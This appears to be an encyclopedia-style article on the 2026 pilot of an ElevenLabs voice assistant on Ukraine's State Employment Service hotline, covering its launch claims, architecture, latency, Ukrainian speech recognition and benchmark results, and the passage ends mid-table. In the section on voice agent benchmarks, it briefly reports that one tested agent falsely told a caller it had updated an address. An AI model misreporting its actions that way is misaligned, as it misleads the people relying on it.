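# The AI Voice Assistant on Ukraine's State Employment Service Hotline

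## The July 2026 launch and the claim to be Ukraine's first

On 21 July 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Economy announced in *Ministry of Economy Launches Ukraine’s First AI Voice Assistant* (2026) that an AI voice assistant was answering phone calls to the State Employment Service. This public body registers unemployed people, pays unemployment benefit, offers training and matches people with jobs. The assistant understands callers speaking in their own words and replies in a synthetic voice. The ministry developed it with ElevenLabs, a company that specialises in AI speech, and was running it as a pilot.

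People who call the hotline may now reach the assistant instead of a member of staff, and can ask questions in their own words at any hour. ElevenLabs, in *Transforming Ukraine's employment services with AI voice agents*, describes an assistant that speaks Ukrainian, handles routine questions and transfers the call when the caller needs a person. It has no access to the employment service's records on individual people, so someone who wants to know the status of their own payment still has to speak to a member of staff.

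Nearly everything on the public record about the assistant comes from the ministry and its supplier, and both want it to succeed. The announcement contains no price, no technical description and no account of who did which part of the work. In it, Oswin Kruger Ruiz, who leads public-sector engineering at ElevenLabs, said the company had worked closely with the ministry on the system. ElevenLabs says in its case study that the assistant runs on ElevenAgents, its platform for building such agents, and that its engineers have worked alongside Ukrainian teams.

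The English text of the announcement misspells the surname of Oleksandr Tsybort, the deputy minister who presented the pilot, as "Tsybor". ElevenLabs and the ministry's own page about the post, *Deputy Minister for Digital Development, Digital Transformations and Digitalization*, both use Tsybort. The business news site Delo.ua also includes the final t, writing Циборт in *Голосовий AI-асистент почав приймати дзвінки у Державній службі зайнятості*. The cabinet appointed him in September 2024. Before joining the government, he ran a group of online retail companies selling Apple accessories.

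The ministry's name varies too. It signed the English text as the Ministry of Economy and Environment, while its Ukrainian website also included agriculture in the name. The government was splitting agriculture off again that month. USM reported in *The Rada appointed Taras Vysotsky as Minister of Agricultural Policy of Ukraine* that parliament voted in a separate agriculture minister on 16 July, five days before the announcement. All these names refer to the same Ministry of Economy.

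### The State Employment Service and its hotline

By 29 December 2025, more than 640,000 people had used the State Employment Service that year, almost 358,000 of them unemployed, according to Захаров's *Over 315,000 Ukrainians have found employment* on the news site hmh.news. More than 257,000 people received unemployment benefit, averaging about 5,000 hryvnia. Over 93,000 took training, and some 394,000 found work, more than 315,000 of them directly through the service's support. The service also sent almost 29,000 people into temporary or socially useful work and paid employers part of the wage costs of about 20,000 more. Schemes like these have conditions and deadlines that people would understandably want to ask somebody about.

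Before the voice assistant, the employment service already had two digital tools, neither of which answers phone calls. The first is a mobile app, launched in November 2024, which the United Nations Development Programme built with Polish and German money. Job seekers can use it to join an electronic queue, look for vacancies or receive training vouchers, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Economy in *Poland, Germany and UNDP support the launch of a new digital app* (2024). The second is an AI assistant that helps people search for jobs based on their résumés, which appeared around September 2025 and which dev.ua reported on in *Analyze resumes and offer vacancies*.

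Operators at the service's contact centre answer its calls, and so far they have mainly given information and advice. Yuliia Zhovtiak, the service's director, describes a plan for the centre to deliver services remotely as well. Call traffic is modest for a body of this size. Tsybort put it at around 4,000 calls a month, which would be about 48,000 a year, compared with 640,000 people served. The ministry expects the monthly figure to grow to 80,000.

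When an air raid alert sounds, operators have to leave their desks for a shelter, and according to ElevenLabs, calls then go unanswered. Nobody can plan shifts around alerts, and hiring more operators does not help much because one alert empties the whole room. Alerts in Ukraine often cover only some regions, so a person in a region without an alert may call a contact centre whose staff are all in a shelter. Spreading operators over several cities would reduce the problem but require several offices. Software on a remote server can keep running during an alert, though it still depends on power and telephone connections.

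The ministry also mentions a second gap, the hours when the office is closed. ElevenLabs writes that calls outside working hours made up more than 20% of the total and previously went unanswered. This gap has little to do with the war, since any public office that closes in the evening has it, and night shifts or a callback service could also fill it. An agency in a country at peace using Ukraine as a model would share this reason for an assistant but not the first.

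### Menus, scripted bots, chatbots and voice assistants

Machines have answered phones for decades, so whether the employment service's assistant is new depends on what kind of machine it is. The oldest kind still in wide use is the keypad menu, which the industry calls interactive voice response. A recording lists options and the caller presses a number. The system responds only to the key pressed, so a caller whose problem is not on the list has to guess or wait for an operator. Consulting firms now sell voice agents as the replacement. In *Now available*, Khairnar, Safari and Kazmi (2025) advertise one from PwC, promising natural conversation and fewer transferred calls than with these traditional systems.

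A scripted voice bot goes a step further by letting the caller speak. But its designers write every question in advance, and it recognizes only the answers they expected. This works well for collecting meter readings. The Ukrainian product page *Automated Meter Reading Collection* offers utilities such a bot for 2,000 hryvnia a month. A resident calls at any time of day, the bot asks for the reading, and the system stores the number. A bot with only that script couldn't answer a resident who asked why last month's bill was so high.

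A text chatbot communicates in writing, on a website or in a messaging app. Some chatbots follow a script, and others use generative AI, which composes new text, speech or images instead of choosing from ready-made items. The support chatbot for Diia, Ukraine's app and web portal for public services, uses generative AI. Babel, in *More than half of the requests in “Diia” are already processed*, reported that it runs on ChatGPT, replies in Telegram, Viber and Facebook Messenger, and covers more than 45 of the most popular services. The digital minister said it closed more than half of users' requests without a human.

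The employment service's assistant uses generative AI to answer phone calls. Callers can phrase their questions as they like, and the system composes its replies on the spot. This flexibility carries a risk for the agency, because the assistant can produce false statements that sound as fluent as true ones. A keypad menu can be out of date, but it plays only sentences that somebody approved.

Some contact centres use AI to help operators rather than to answer callers. YASNO, an energy supplier, gave its operators a tool that finds information for them while they handle an inquiry. Microsoft (2025), which supplied the technology, reports that this cut the time per inquiry from 4.5 minutes to 3.5. The customer still deals with a person, who can catch a wrong suggestion before passing it on, whereas the employment service's assistant replies to callers directly, without an operator checking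 what it says first.

### From the agreement to the announcement

The assistant grew out of an agreement between ElevenLabs and a different ministry, the Ministry of Digital Transformation, which is in charge of Diia. The ministry announced the partnership on 26 September 2025 at IT Arena, a technology conference in Lviv. Tech.eu covered the event in *Ukrainian government taps ElevenLabs to power its ‘agentive state’ vision*, and the government site Digital State UA reported the news in *Ukrainian government services to «speak» via AI*. The first product was a "digital twin" of Mykhailo Fedorov, the digital minister at the time. It is a chatbot that accepts voice messages and replies in a copy of his voice. The published plans also included Diia, education platforms and the ministry's internal tools for staff, but not the employment service's hotline.

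ElevenLabs's own publications disagree about when the two sides signed their memorandum of understanding. Its case study on the hotline says they signed it "earlier this year", which must mean 2026, because the case study already counts the voice layer of Diia.AI, Diia's AI assistant, among the company's work. But Cave's article for ElevenLabs, *Ukraine’s first AI admissions officer is available 24/7 and speaks Ukrainian*, gives 2025.

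The partnership became public in September 2025, and the memorandum followed by 7 November that year. ElevenLabs's *Building the First Agentic Government with Ukraine* describes the signing with Fedorov during a visit to Kyiv, and Ellis (2025) summarised that account on 7 November in *Ukraine Pioneers AI-Driven Government Services with ElevenLabs Partnership*. The day before, *Voice AI in Diia* (2025), from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, reported that Fedorov and Mati Staniszewski, the head of ElevenLabs, met at the WINWIN Summit to agree on future cooperation. According to dev.ua's *Voice AI from ElevenLabs will appear in Diia and other government services*, they concluded the agreement there. These reports most likely describe the same deal.

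The Ministry of Economy was involved from the start. ElevenLabs listed it among the ministries it met on the Kyiv visit and wrote that it was bringing AI agents into Obrii, now the ministry's digital system for the labour market. The phone assistant is part of Obrii. In February 2026 Danylo Tsvok, chief AI officer at Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, showed demonstration versions of two voice products at an ElevenLabs event in London. The ministry did not name them in *Ukrainians will be able to communicate with the government by voice* (2026), so it is unclear whether the hotline assistant was one of them.

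Neither the ministry nor ElevenLabs has given the date of the assistant's first call, but their figures allow an estimate. ElevenLabs counts 2,698 calls in the first 80 days. The ministry reported nearly 2,700 on 21 July, which looks like the same count. The assistant was therefore probably taking calls by 2 May 2026, 80 days earlier. If so, it had been taking public calls for at least eleven weeks before the ministry announced it.

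The two parties also describe the assistant's status differently. The ministry writes that the assistant is "operating in pilot mode" and that after the pilot it will evaluate the results and look at extending the system to other government services. ElevenLabs lists the assistant among deployments "now in production", though further down the same text it also uses the word pilot and quotes Tsybort speaking of "the pilot with ElevenLabs". The descriptions can both be true, because a software company considers a system in production when real users depend on it, as callers did here, even if the ministry has not yet committed to keeping it. The ministry's description is the better guide to the assistant's future because the ministry will decide whether to keep it. The ministry has set no public end date for the pilot, and the 80 days are only the period that ElevenLabs chose to report on.

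### How far the word "first" holds

The ministry worded its claim in several ways. Its Ukrainian headline, *Мінекономіки запустило першого в Україні голосового AI-асистента у контакт-центрі Державної служби зайнятості*, announces the first voice AI assistant in Ukraine, at the State Employment Service's contact centre, which could be read as the first such assistant anywhere in the country. The English headline limits the claim to a government hotline. Further down, the ministry says more exactly that this is the first time generative AI has received incoming calls on an official government hotline in Ukraine. Delo.ua repeated both the broad claim and the exact one. The computer magazine Компьютерное Обозрение reported the launch a day later, in *AI почав приймати дзвінки на гарячій лінії служби зайнятості* (2026), without using the word "first".

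The broad version of the claim is wrong. Around the beginning of December 2025, dev.ua reported in *Epicenter launched an AI assistant that already handles 30% of customer requests* that the retail chain Epicentr had an AI assistant handling about a third of calls to its contact centre without human help. That was about five months before the latest date on which the employment service's pilot is likely to have started.

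Even if restricted to government, the claim fails if any kind of voice software counts, because Fedorov's digital twin was exchanging voice messages with the public in the autumn of 2025. The digital ministry also presented a voice mode for Diia.AI on 15 July 2026, six days before the hotline announcement, but this was not earlier than the hotline assistant if the latter was taking calls by the beginning of May. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation explains in *Just say your request* (2026) that a user of the Diia web portal presses a button, speaks, and receives the answer both aloud and as text on the screen. ElevenLabs supplied the voice technology for both assistants. Unlike the hotline assistant, Diia.AI can look up a user's insurance record or order an income certificate, and GovInsider, in *Ukrainian residents can now speak to its government portal Diia.AI*, also lists access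 to personal records among its functions. But it needs a screen and an internet connection, and people cannot phone it.

The same goes for the Military Institute of Taras Shevchenko National University of Kyiv (VIKNU), which trains officers. It put an ElevenLabs agent on its admissions web page to answer prospective cadets' questions about fitness requirements, grades and degree programmes. By Cave's account, staff set it up in two days, it held 32 conversations on its first day, and within weeks it was handling about 80% of routine inquiries. Cave's text is undated but probably predates July 2026, because it describes the use of ElevenLabs' technology in Diia as still being explored. VIKNU claims to be the first educational institution in Ukraine with an AI admissions agent, which does not conflict with the claim made for the employment service's assistant.

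Vendors offer scripted bots to Ukrainian utilities, and a state or city phone line may well have used one long before 2026. The ministry's exact wording allows for this because it claims only the first generative AI system on a government phone line in Ukraine, and a bot that plays prepared questions is not generative AI. The English headline's phrase, "AI voice assistant for a government hotline", is easier to dispute. Some scripted bots use AI to recognise speech, and their makers could reasonably call them AI voice assistants. The ministry offers no survey of earlier systems to rule out such a predecessor.

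The most serious rival is the digital ministry's own hotline. In early April 2026 Oleksandr Bornyakov, the acting digital minister, told the Forbes AI Day conference that the ministry was bringing voice AI into its services with ElevenLabs, and showed the first of its new AI consultants. dev.ua reported in *The state gets a voice* that this consultant would advise callers to the ministry's hotline around the clock. It would meet every condition in the Ministry of Economy's exact claim: it would take incoming calls on a government hotline and, since it extends an existing AI chat consultant, would almost certainly use generative AI. The public also heard of it more than three months before hearing of the employment service's assistant.

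Which line was first depends on when each took its first call from the public. dev.ua wrote about the digital ministry's line in the future tense and gave no starting date. If it opened within a few weeks of the speech, it may have come before the employment service's pilot. Two signs suggest that it did not. ElevenLabs, which supplied both lines, lists AI tutors and the voice of Diia.AI among its other work for the Ukrainian state, but not the digital ministry's line. The two ministries are also developing Obrii together, according to Компьютерное Обозрение, so the Ministry of Economy would probably have known if the digital ministry's line had opened first. Neither sign is proof, since an omission from a marketing text means little and a ministry's press office may not check such things closely.

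Only the ministry's own narrow version of the claim therefore holds, with a qualification: the employment service's assistant is the first generative AI known to have taken incoming calls on a Ukrainian government hotline. The claim would be false if the digital ministry's line turned out to have started earlier.

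## How the assistant turns a phone call into an answer

The assistant runs on ElevenLabs' *ElevenAgents* platform, whose documentation lists four components. Speech recognition turns the caller's speech into text, a language model works out what the caller wants and composes the reply, and speech synthesis turns that reply into sound. A fourth model controls when the assistant speaks and when it waits.

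ElevenLabs has confirmed much less about the hotline than about its platform. It writes in its case study that the assistant understands a range of accents over compressed phone audio and checks that an operator is available before transferring a call. A call to the hotline probably goes through the steps ElevenLabs describes for its platform, but the settings and exact models may differ.

### One question from start to finish

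A caller might ask, "Which documents do I need to register as unemployed, and can I do it online?" The phone network carries the caller's voice to the contact centre as a digital signal. ElevenAgents can connect to an existing telephone system through a SIP trunk (an internet link that carries phone calls) or through Twilio (a company that connects software to the phone network). The ministry has not said which connection the hotline uses.

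Speech recognition starts while the caller is still talking. ElevenLabs' recogniser for live speech, Scribe v2 Realtime, runs about 150 milliseconds behind the voice, according to *Interaction models*, an article on Limebear's website. At the same time, ElevenLabs' turn-taking software estimates whether the caller has finished, from the wording as well as from silence. A sentence that breaks off at "and can I", for example, is clearly unfinished. Simpler systems wait for a fixed stretch of silence, so they may start answering when the caller only pauses for breath after "unemployed".

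Once the caller's turn seems complete, the system sends text to the language model. According to ElevenLabs' *Unpacking ElevenAgent's Orchestration Engine*, this text begins with the system prompt, which holds the organisation's standing instructions, followed by the conversation so far, along with passages from the knowledge base and a description of every tool the model may use. Because the model receives the whole conversation each time, the caller can ask "And how long does that take?" without repeating the subject.

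The model then composes a reply or calls a tool, which is a function in another program, such as a database lookup or a call transfer. The hotline assistant can transfer calls to operators but cannot look up case files. An organisation can set a tool to run while the assistant is speaking, for example while it says "Let me check that for you", or only after it has finished. ElevenLabs recommends the second option for transfers, so that callers can hear about the transfer and object before it starts. The question about documents needs only a reply.

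Speech synthesis produces the reply piece by piece, so the caller hears the first words while the software is still working on the rest. The cycle starts again with the caller's next sentence.

Neither the ministry nor ElevenLabs has disclosed which language model composes the hotline's replies. ElevenAgents customers can choose models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, use open models hosted by ElevenLabs, or connect their own. The choice affects the speed, the price and the quality of the Ukrainian, so an agency that wanted to copy the service would need to know which model it uses. Murphy (2026), in *Building the interaction layer for AI*, reported that in November 2026 ElevenLabs previewed a system that can pick a different language model for each part of a conversation, with a cheap one for sorting requests and a stronger one for hard questions. The company has not said that the hotline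 will use this system.

### A chain of models or a single one

Engineers call this chain a cascade. The alternative is a single model that takes in speech and produces speech, with no written text in between. OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 works this way, and developers have been able to build on it since September 2026.

The main argument for a single model is timing. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) argues that every handoff in a chain adds delay and can lose the rhythm of the conversation. In *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani (2026) attribute much of the problem to the turn detector. It can cut the caller off by guessing too early that the caller has finished, or make the reply feel slow by guessing too late. In the older systems they describe, the language model could not start until the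 detector had decided. A single model can also pick up hesitation or distress in a voice, which a plain transcript leaves out.

The chain is easier to repair and inspect than a single model. Limebear points out that engineers can replace one stage without rebuilding the others, so the employment service could switch to a better Ukrainian speech recogniser and keep everything else. The reply also exists as text before the caller hears it, so an agency can check or block it. GPT-Live-1, a single model, also supplies transcripts and reply text, so an agency can still have written records without a chain.

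Separate speech recognition still seems more accurate on details. In *What does it mean for a speech-to-speech model to understand a caller?*, Parloa, a company that sells AI phone agents, compared a single model, GPT-Live-1, with dedicated recognisers under phone-like conditions. GPT-Live-1's error rate was within about three percentage points of theirs in ordinary English and German conversation, but this did not hold for information that software has to capture exactly. Parloa tested five languages, not including Ukrainian.

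The two designs are also converging. GPT-Live-1 passes harder reasoning to a separate text model, and ElevenLabs now offers its own speech-to-speech models inside ElevenAgents. Limebear describes ElevenLabs' conversation pipeline as a cascade, so the hotline more likely uses one, though neither party has confirmed this. A cascade would also suit a public information line, which can tolerate a slightly slower reply more easily than a wrong one.

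### A delay budget for one turn

The delay a caller notices runs from their last word to the assistant's first. Limebear writes that the full cycle can take less than a second, depending on how the customer sets it up. If the target is one second, ElevenLabs' published figures account for about a third of it.

| Part of the delay | Milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Speech recognition catches up with the last word | about 150 |
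| Orchestration software passes data between the models | up to 100 |
| Speech synthesis, with the fast Flash v2.5 model | about 75 |
| **Subtotal** | **about 325** |
| Left for detecting the end of the turn, the language model and the connections | about 675 |
| **Target** | **1,000** |

These are the supplier's figures for its products, and nobody has published measurements from the hotline. The real delay is probably longer, because the 75 milliseconds cover only the model's computing time, as ElevenLabs notes. The company also sells a more expressive synthetic voice, but Limebear doesn't give its speed.

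Everything else has to fit into the remaining 675 milliseconds, and the language model is the least predictable part. If the model needed 1,500 milliseconds to produce its first words, the total would be 1,825 milliseconds before counting turn detection and the connections. Language models write in tokens, which are short pieces of words, and they split a Ukrainian word into two to three times as many tokens as its English equivalent, according to a paper on faster text generation in the *Proceedings of the Fifth Ukrainian Natural Language Processing Conference* (2026). The model therefore needs more steps in Ukrainian than in English before the first phrase is ready to speak.

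A response time of about a second is a realistic target for current systems. In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) measured between 0.90 and 1.15 seconds for three commercial voice agents. Each figure averages the time an agent took to reply and the time it took to stop when a caller interrupted.

The language model can save time by starting a reply before the software is sure that the caller has finished. If the caller keeps talking, the software discards the draft. ElevenLabs offers this as speculative turn-taking but gives no figure for its cost. The telephone company Telnyx estimates that a similar function saves about 150 to 250 milliseconds but requires 50 to 70% more calls to the language model. The saving is a large part of the 675 milliseconds, but the agency pays for many discarded replies.

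When the language model is slow to respond, ElevenAgents can fill the gap with a short phrase such as "Let me think", so the caller knows the line is still working. Otherwise many callers would say "Hello?", and the software would have to determine whether that was a new question.

Callers can also be slow to respond. ElevenLabs' *Conversation flow* suggests that an agent wait through 5 to 10 seconds of silence before speaking again in a quick exchange, and 10 to 30 seconds if people need time to think. An older version of the guide also recommends a "patient" setting for collecting phone numbers and addresses, which people tend to say in groups with pauses between them. A caller looking for a letter from the employment service would need the longer wait.

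If the caller interrupts the answer to say "Wait, I've already registered", the assistant has to stop talking and deal with the new information. If the caller only says "mm-hmm", it should carry on. Organisations can set which short words ElevenAgents ignores.

Returning to an unfinished answer is harder. In *Joi-Bench-Task*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interrupted five commercial voice agents while each was reading out a five-item report. Although instructed to resume afterwards, four of the five agents left out at least 23% of the information on average. The test covered agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI but not ElevenLabs. On an employment hotline, such an omission could lead a caller to arrive at the office without a required document.

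### How well software recognises Ukrainian

The usual measure of speech recognition is word error rate. To calculate it, a tester compares the software's transcript with a correct one and counts the wrong words (substitutions, S), the extra words (insertions, I) and the missing words (deletions, D). The tester then divides the sum by the number of words in the correct transcript, N. As *Code-Switching in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) gives the formula:

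WER = (S + I + D) / N

If a caller says, "I do not receive unemployment benefit", and the software writes, "I do receive unemployment benefits", one word is missing and one is wrong, so the word error rate is (1 + 0 + 1) / 6, or about 33%. Both errors count equally, even though the missing "not" reverses the meaning and the extra "s" is harmless.

Most published speech recognition results for Ukrainian come from FLEURS, a collection of sentences that people read aloud in many languages. ElevenLabs gives scores for its first Scribe recogniser and three competitors in *Free Ukrainian Speech to Text Transcription*. Handy, a free dictation program, ranks 16 open models in *best model by language*. In *Building ASR Resources for the Hutsul Dialect of Ukrainian*, Kyslyi, Orlovskyi and colleagues (2026) tested recognisers on a novel in the dialect of the Hutsuls, who live in the Carpathian mountains.

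| Recogniser | Ukrainian test set | Word error rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scribe v1 | FLEURS | 3.5% | ElevenLabs |
| Gemini Flash 2 | FLEURS | 4.0% | ElevenLabs |
| Deepgram Nova 2 | FLEURS | 8.7% | ElevenLabs |
| Whisper large-v3 | FLEURS | 9.5% | ElevenLabs |
| Whisper large-v3 | FLEURS | 6.28% | Handy |
| Parakeet-ultra | FLEURS | 5.71% | Handy |
| Nemotron 3.5 streaming | FLEURS | 14.88% | Handy |
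| Scribe v1 | Common Voice (volunteers reading sentences) | 5.5% | ElevenLabs |
| Whisper large-v3 | Hutsul novel, one reader | 60.79% | Kyslyi and colleagues |

Whisper large-v3 has two quite different scores on FLEURS. Testers can treat punctuation, numerals and spelling variants differently, and they can run the same model with different settings, so scores from ElevenLabs and Handy are not directly comparable. ElevenLabs' own page lists two figures for Scribe v1 on FLEURS, 3.5% in its table and 3.1% in the text above it.

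These low error rates were also measured under easier conditions than a hotline call. People reading a sentence aloud do not hesitate or change their minds halfway, and software that transcribes a finished recording can use the end of a sentence to make sense of its beginning, while a phone assistant has to work live. In Handy's ranking, the Nemotron model, which is built for live use, made about twice as many errors as a Parakeet model of similar size, although the two also differ in other ways. ElevenLabs' *Scribe v2 Realtime* gives 93.5% accuracy for the company's live recogniser across 30 European and Asian languages, and ElevenLabs says the newer Scribe v3 Live makes 43% fewer errors. Neither figure is specific to Ukrainian.

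The phone line removes part of the voice. Traditional phone systems sample sound 8,000 times per second, which preserves frequencies only up to about 4,000 hertz. Much of the difference between sounds such as "s" and "f" lies above that, so people spelling a surname over the phone often have to give a word that starts with each letter. Scribe v2 Realtime accepts a common compressed phone format directly, but no recogniser can recover frequencies the line didn't carry.

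Dialect can cause far more errors. Further training on the Hutsul recordings cut Whisper large-v3's error rate from 60.79% to 14.32%. This is an extreme case, because the recordings are of one person reading a novel full of archaic words. Orlovskyi, Guzii and colleagues later collected speech from 40 Hutsul speakers, as they report in the Ukrainian conference proceedings. Their trained model got 3.24% of characters wrong for speakers like those in its training data, but between 5.33% and 17.24% for others.

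*Automatic Speech Recognition of Ukrainian Spontaneous Trauma-Related Speech* (2025) found that when people talked freely about traumatic experiences, dialect significantly affected the accuracy of the transcripts, but the intensity of the emotional stimulus had no statistically significant effect. This is mildly encouraging for a hotline that takes calls from people who have lost their jobs in wartime, because it suggests that strong emotion may affect transcription less than one would expect.

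Many Ukrainians also mix Ukrainian and Russian, which is known as surzhyk. An otherwise Ukrainian sentence may contain Russian words, particularly nouns, as *What are Foundation Models Cooking in the Post-Soviet World?* (2025) explains. Equivalent words in the two languages are often nearly identical, such as Ukrainian *пиріг* and Russian *пирог* ("pie"). Scribe v2 Realtime can detect when a speaker changes language during a conversation, but surzhyk speakers can switch within a phrase, and many of their words could belong to either language.

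The closest evidence on how ElevenLabs handles mixed-language speech comes from other language pairs. *Benchmarking Commercial ASR Systems on Code-Switching Speech* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee et al., 2026) tested five commercial recognisers on Arabic, Persian and German speech mixed with English. ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 had the lowest word error rate, 13.2%. It is hard to say how far this result applies to Ukrainian mixed with Russian, since those languages are much closer to each other than Arabic and English are.

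Names and numbers are hard to recognise in every language because the rest of the sentence gives few clues to them. Li and Ray (2026), in *mu-bench*, collected 4,270 utterances from phone calls to an AI banking agent. The calls were in English, Spanish, Turkish, Vietnamese and Mandarin, and many of the utterances were names, email addresses and confirmation codes. Because word error rate treats harmless and harmful mistakes alike, they had a language model judge whether each transcript kept the meaning. Its judgements agreed with human raters much better than exact word matching did. The best of six commercial recognisers lost the meaning of 11.9% of the utterances.

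The hotline assistant avoids some of this difficulty because it does not open case files, so it doesn't need to match a caller's name or number to a record. It still has to recognize the dates and amounts in a question. If the ministry connected it to personal records, one of the first things to test would be how well it recognizes names and numbers.

### Speaking Ukrainian aloud

The assistant can also mispronounce its reply. Ukrainian stress can fall on almost any syllable, and ordinary writing does not mark it. The word *плачу* means "I cry" when stressed on the first syllable and "I pay" when stressed on the second. Speech synthesis has to infer the stress from context, and a mistake with this word would be noticeable in a call about benefits or contributions.

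Numbers raise a similar problem because Ukrainian has seven grammatical cases, and numerals change their endings as nouns do. A language model may write "5000", but the synthetic voice has to pronounce it *п'ять тисяч* in one sentence and *п'яти тисяч* in another. An agency can reduce the risk of errors by having the language model write numbers out in words, provided the model gets the endings right.

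It may not always do so. Galeshchuk, Maksymiuk and colleagues, also in the Ukrainian conference proceedings, had professional linguists write a test of Ukrainian grammar and spelling. The best large language model scored 59.6%, and the best smaller one scored 42.1%. The test covers the norms of standard Ukrainian, and a caller would easily understand many sentences that break them. But the assistant speaks for the state, and correct Ukrainian is politically important in Ukraine.

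ElevenLabs describes the hotline's Ukrainian as natural and says callers trust the voice. Neither the company nor the ministry has published a listening test or a count of mispronounced words. An agency could count them cheaply by asking a few native speakers to mark the errors in a hundred recorded replies.

### Voice agents on realistic tasks

A voice assistant can recognise speech well and sound pleasant but still fail to give callers what they called for. Ray and colleagues, who work at the software company Sierra and at Princeton University, built τ-Voice to measure how much of a text agent's ability remains in a spoken conversation. The test has 278 customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telecoms company, such as exchanging an item or changing a flight. A simulated caller with a synthetic voice talks to the agent, and a program then checks whether the company's database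 is in the correct state.

A text agent using GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks. Voice agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI, all built on single speech models, completed 31 to 51% when the caller had a clear American accent and a quiet line. They completed 26 to 38% with background noise, varied accents and interruptions.

Ray and colleagues added these conditions to the shop tasks one at a time to find out which did the most harm. Accents lowered the score by 10 percentage points on average, interruptions and other natural turn-taking by 7, and noise by 4. Accents lowered the score of xAI's agent by 18 points but Google's by only one. The accent figures are rough because the accents were synthetic, but a buyer could not have guessed that gap from the overall scores.

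The researchers also reviewed 91 failed calls. Agents often misheard names and email addresses, even when the caller spelled them out, and then could not complete the identity check. Reasoning errors were at least as common as mishearing. One agent told the caller that it had updated a shipping address when it had not.

Those scores are already out of date. An update to Sierra's *𝜏-voice* put the best voice agent at 67% in April 2026, up from 30% for a model from August 2025. Text agents score at most about 85%. By the autumn, GPT-Live-1 had reached 84.7% on English tasks, according to He and colleagues. The gap between voice and text agents on this kind of task, which was at least 34 points in the March paper, has therefore almost closed.

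Newer tests are harder, and voice agents still fail many of them. He et al. gave each agent five requests at once and then changed something while the agent was working, for instance by adding or withdrawing a request. At best, an agent reported everything it should have in 55% of cases. *DuplexWorld* (2026) places agents in six simulated worlds, and no system completed more than 67.4% of the tasks in any of them. In the world that keeps changing while the caller talks, the best score was 53.3%.

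The employment service's assistant has an easier job than these agents. It doesn't change records or have to identify callers, so two of the most common failures in τ-Voice hardly arise. But its callers do interrupt, speak with accents and ask about several things at once, and the results suggest it may struggle with those calls. The results are weaker evidence about ElevenLabs in particular, because τ-Voice and Joi-Bench-Task did not test its agents and Sierra's update did not compare single models with cascades.

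Performance also varies by language. *τ-Multilingual* (Ray, dos Santos Paiva et al., 2026) extended the test to five other languages over 4,500 calls. Scores in Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi stayed within 3.2 points of English, but fell by 8.4 points in Mandarin and 14.7 in Korean. Agents also failed to respond more often in Korean and interrupted more in Mandarin. The test did not include Ukrainian, and a good English score does not show whether Ukrainian results would be closer to those in Spanish or Korean. An agency choosing a supplier would have to test on real phone lines with Ukrainian callers, including some who speak surzhyk or a regional dialect.

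## Deciding which calls the assistant takes and when an operator takes over

During working hours, operators answer calls to the hotline and the assistant handles about 20% of the routine questions, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Economy. In the evening and at weekends, the assistant answers alone. When there is an air raid alert where the operators work, it takes every call until they return from the shelter.

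Neither the ministry nor its supplier has published the rules for dividing calls between the assistant and the operators. For working hours, it isn't clear who answers first. The assistant could answer every call and pass on those it cannot finish, or the telephone system could send it only the calls that no operator is free to take. ElevenLabs writes that the assistant settles routine questions and passes on calls that require an operator to look at a case file, which suggests that it answers first. But the assistant handled about a quarter of all calls, and more than a fifth of all calls came outside working hours, when every call went to it. Most daytime callers therefore seem to have reached an operator without speaking to the assistant.

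### Detecting an air raid alert

ElevenLabs says only that the assistant "recognizes these moments" and does not explain how it detects an alert. The telephone system might receive alerts electronically from a warning service, a supervisor might switch the line over on the way out, or the software might detect that no operator is logged in. The assistant takes all calls until the operators are back, which may be some time after the alert ends, so the system probably checks the operators' status at least before it switches back.

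An electronic alert feed would react fastest, but it would make the hotline depend on somebody else's security. On 1 November 2026 hackers broke into Air Alert, an officially supported app with 6.6 million users, and sent false warnings of radiation, a chemical threat and street fighting. Antoniuk (2026), in *Russian and Ukrainian hackers hijack emergency apps*, reported that the developers then suspended the service for a time. The app belongs to a larger platform that also includes sirens and an API through which other programs can receive its data. According to 24 Канал's *Розробники "Повітряної тривоги" дали розлогий коментар про злам застосунка* (2026), engineers switched off the servers and had the main functions running again within two hours.

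If the hotline took its alerts from that platform, a false alert could send every caller to the assistant while operators were still at their desks. During the shutdown, the hotline could miss a real alert and treat an empty room as staffed. The damage would have been small, because the attack came late on a Sunday, when the assistant would have been answering alone anyway. The state's own warning system kept working, and LB.ua's *ДСНС* (2026) describes it as sending signals to regional administrations and street sirens. Nobody has said that the hotline uses either system.

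Checking whether operators are logged in avoids this dependence and also works during a power cut or after a burst pipe. But operators running to a shelter may forget to log out, and calls sent to them would then go unanswered. An agency could use both methods and let the assistant take any call that an operator hasn't picked up within, say, 20 seconds.

### What people ring about

The ministry has not published a breakdown of callers' questions, but the Donetsk Regional Employment Center's *Call Center* (2026) describes calls to the center's own phone line, which is staffed by people. Many of the callers have fled the Donetsk region and now live elsewhere in Ukraine. They ask about registration, vacancies, training and state support programmes, while employers ask about compensation and recruitment.

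Some conversations go well beyond providing information. In the Donetsk Regional Employment Center's *A Voice of Support That's Always There* (2025), staff recall a displaced woman who could not find work after moving until a conversation with a specialist helped her see openings she had missed. They also recall a veteran who was unsure about using a training voucher and was persuaded by a clear explanation and some encouragement. The center's *One Phone Call Can Change Your Professional Life* (2026) describes Dmytro, who had worked for the State Emergency Service in Kramatorsk and called about a vacancy in Uzhhorod. The employer had already filled it, but the specialist found him a different job, which he started on 6 May.

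The centre chose these stories to advertise its line, so they do not show how common such calls are. Its numbers are also imprecise. In September 2025 it wrote that hundreds of people called every day, but also that it had given just over 2,700 consultations since January, or about ten a day. Perhaps it counts only longer conversations as consultations. The list of topics is more reliable and matches the one in an earlier notice from the Donetsk Regional Employment Center (2026).

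### Questions the assistant can and cannot finish

Because the assistant cannot open case files and does not read out payment statuses or application details, it can finish a question only if the answer doesn't depend on what is in the caller's file. Sorting typical questions by that rule gives roughly this result:

| Question | Can the assistant finish it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How do I register as unemployed? | Yes | The options are public |
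| Which documents should I bring? | Usually | It must first ask about the caller's situation |
| How do you calculate unemployment benefit? | Yes | A general rule applies |
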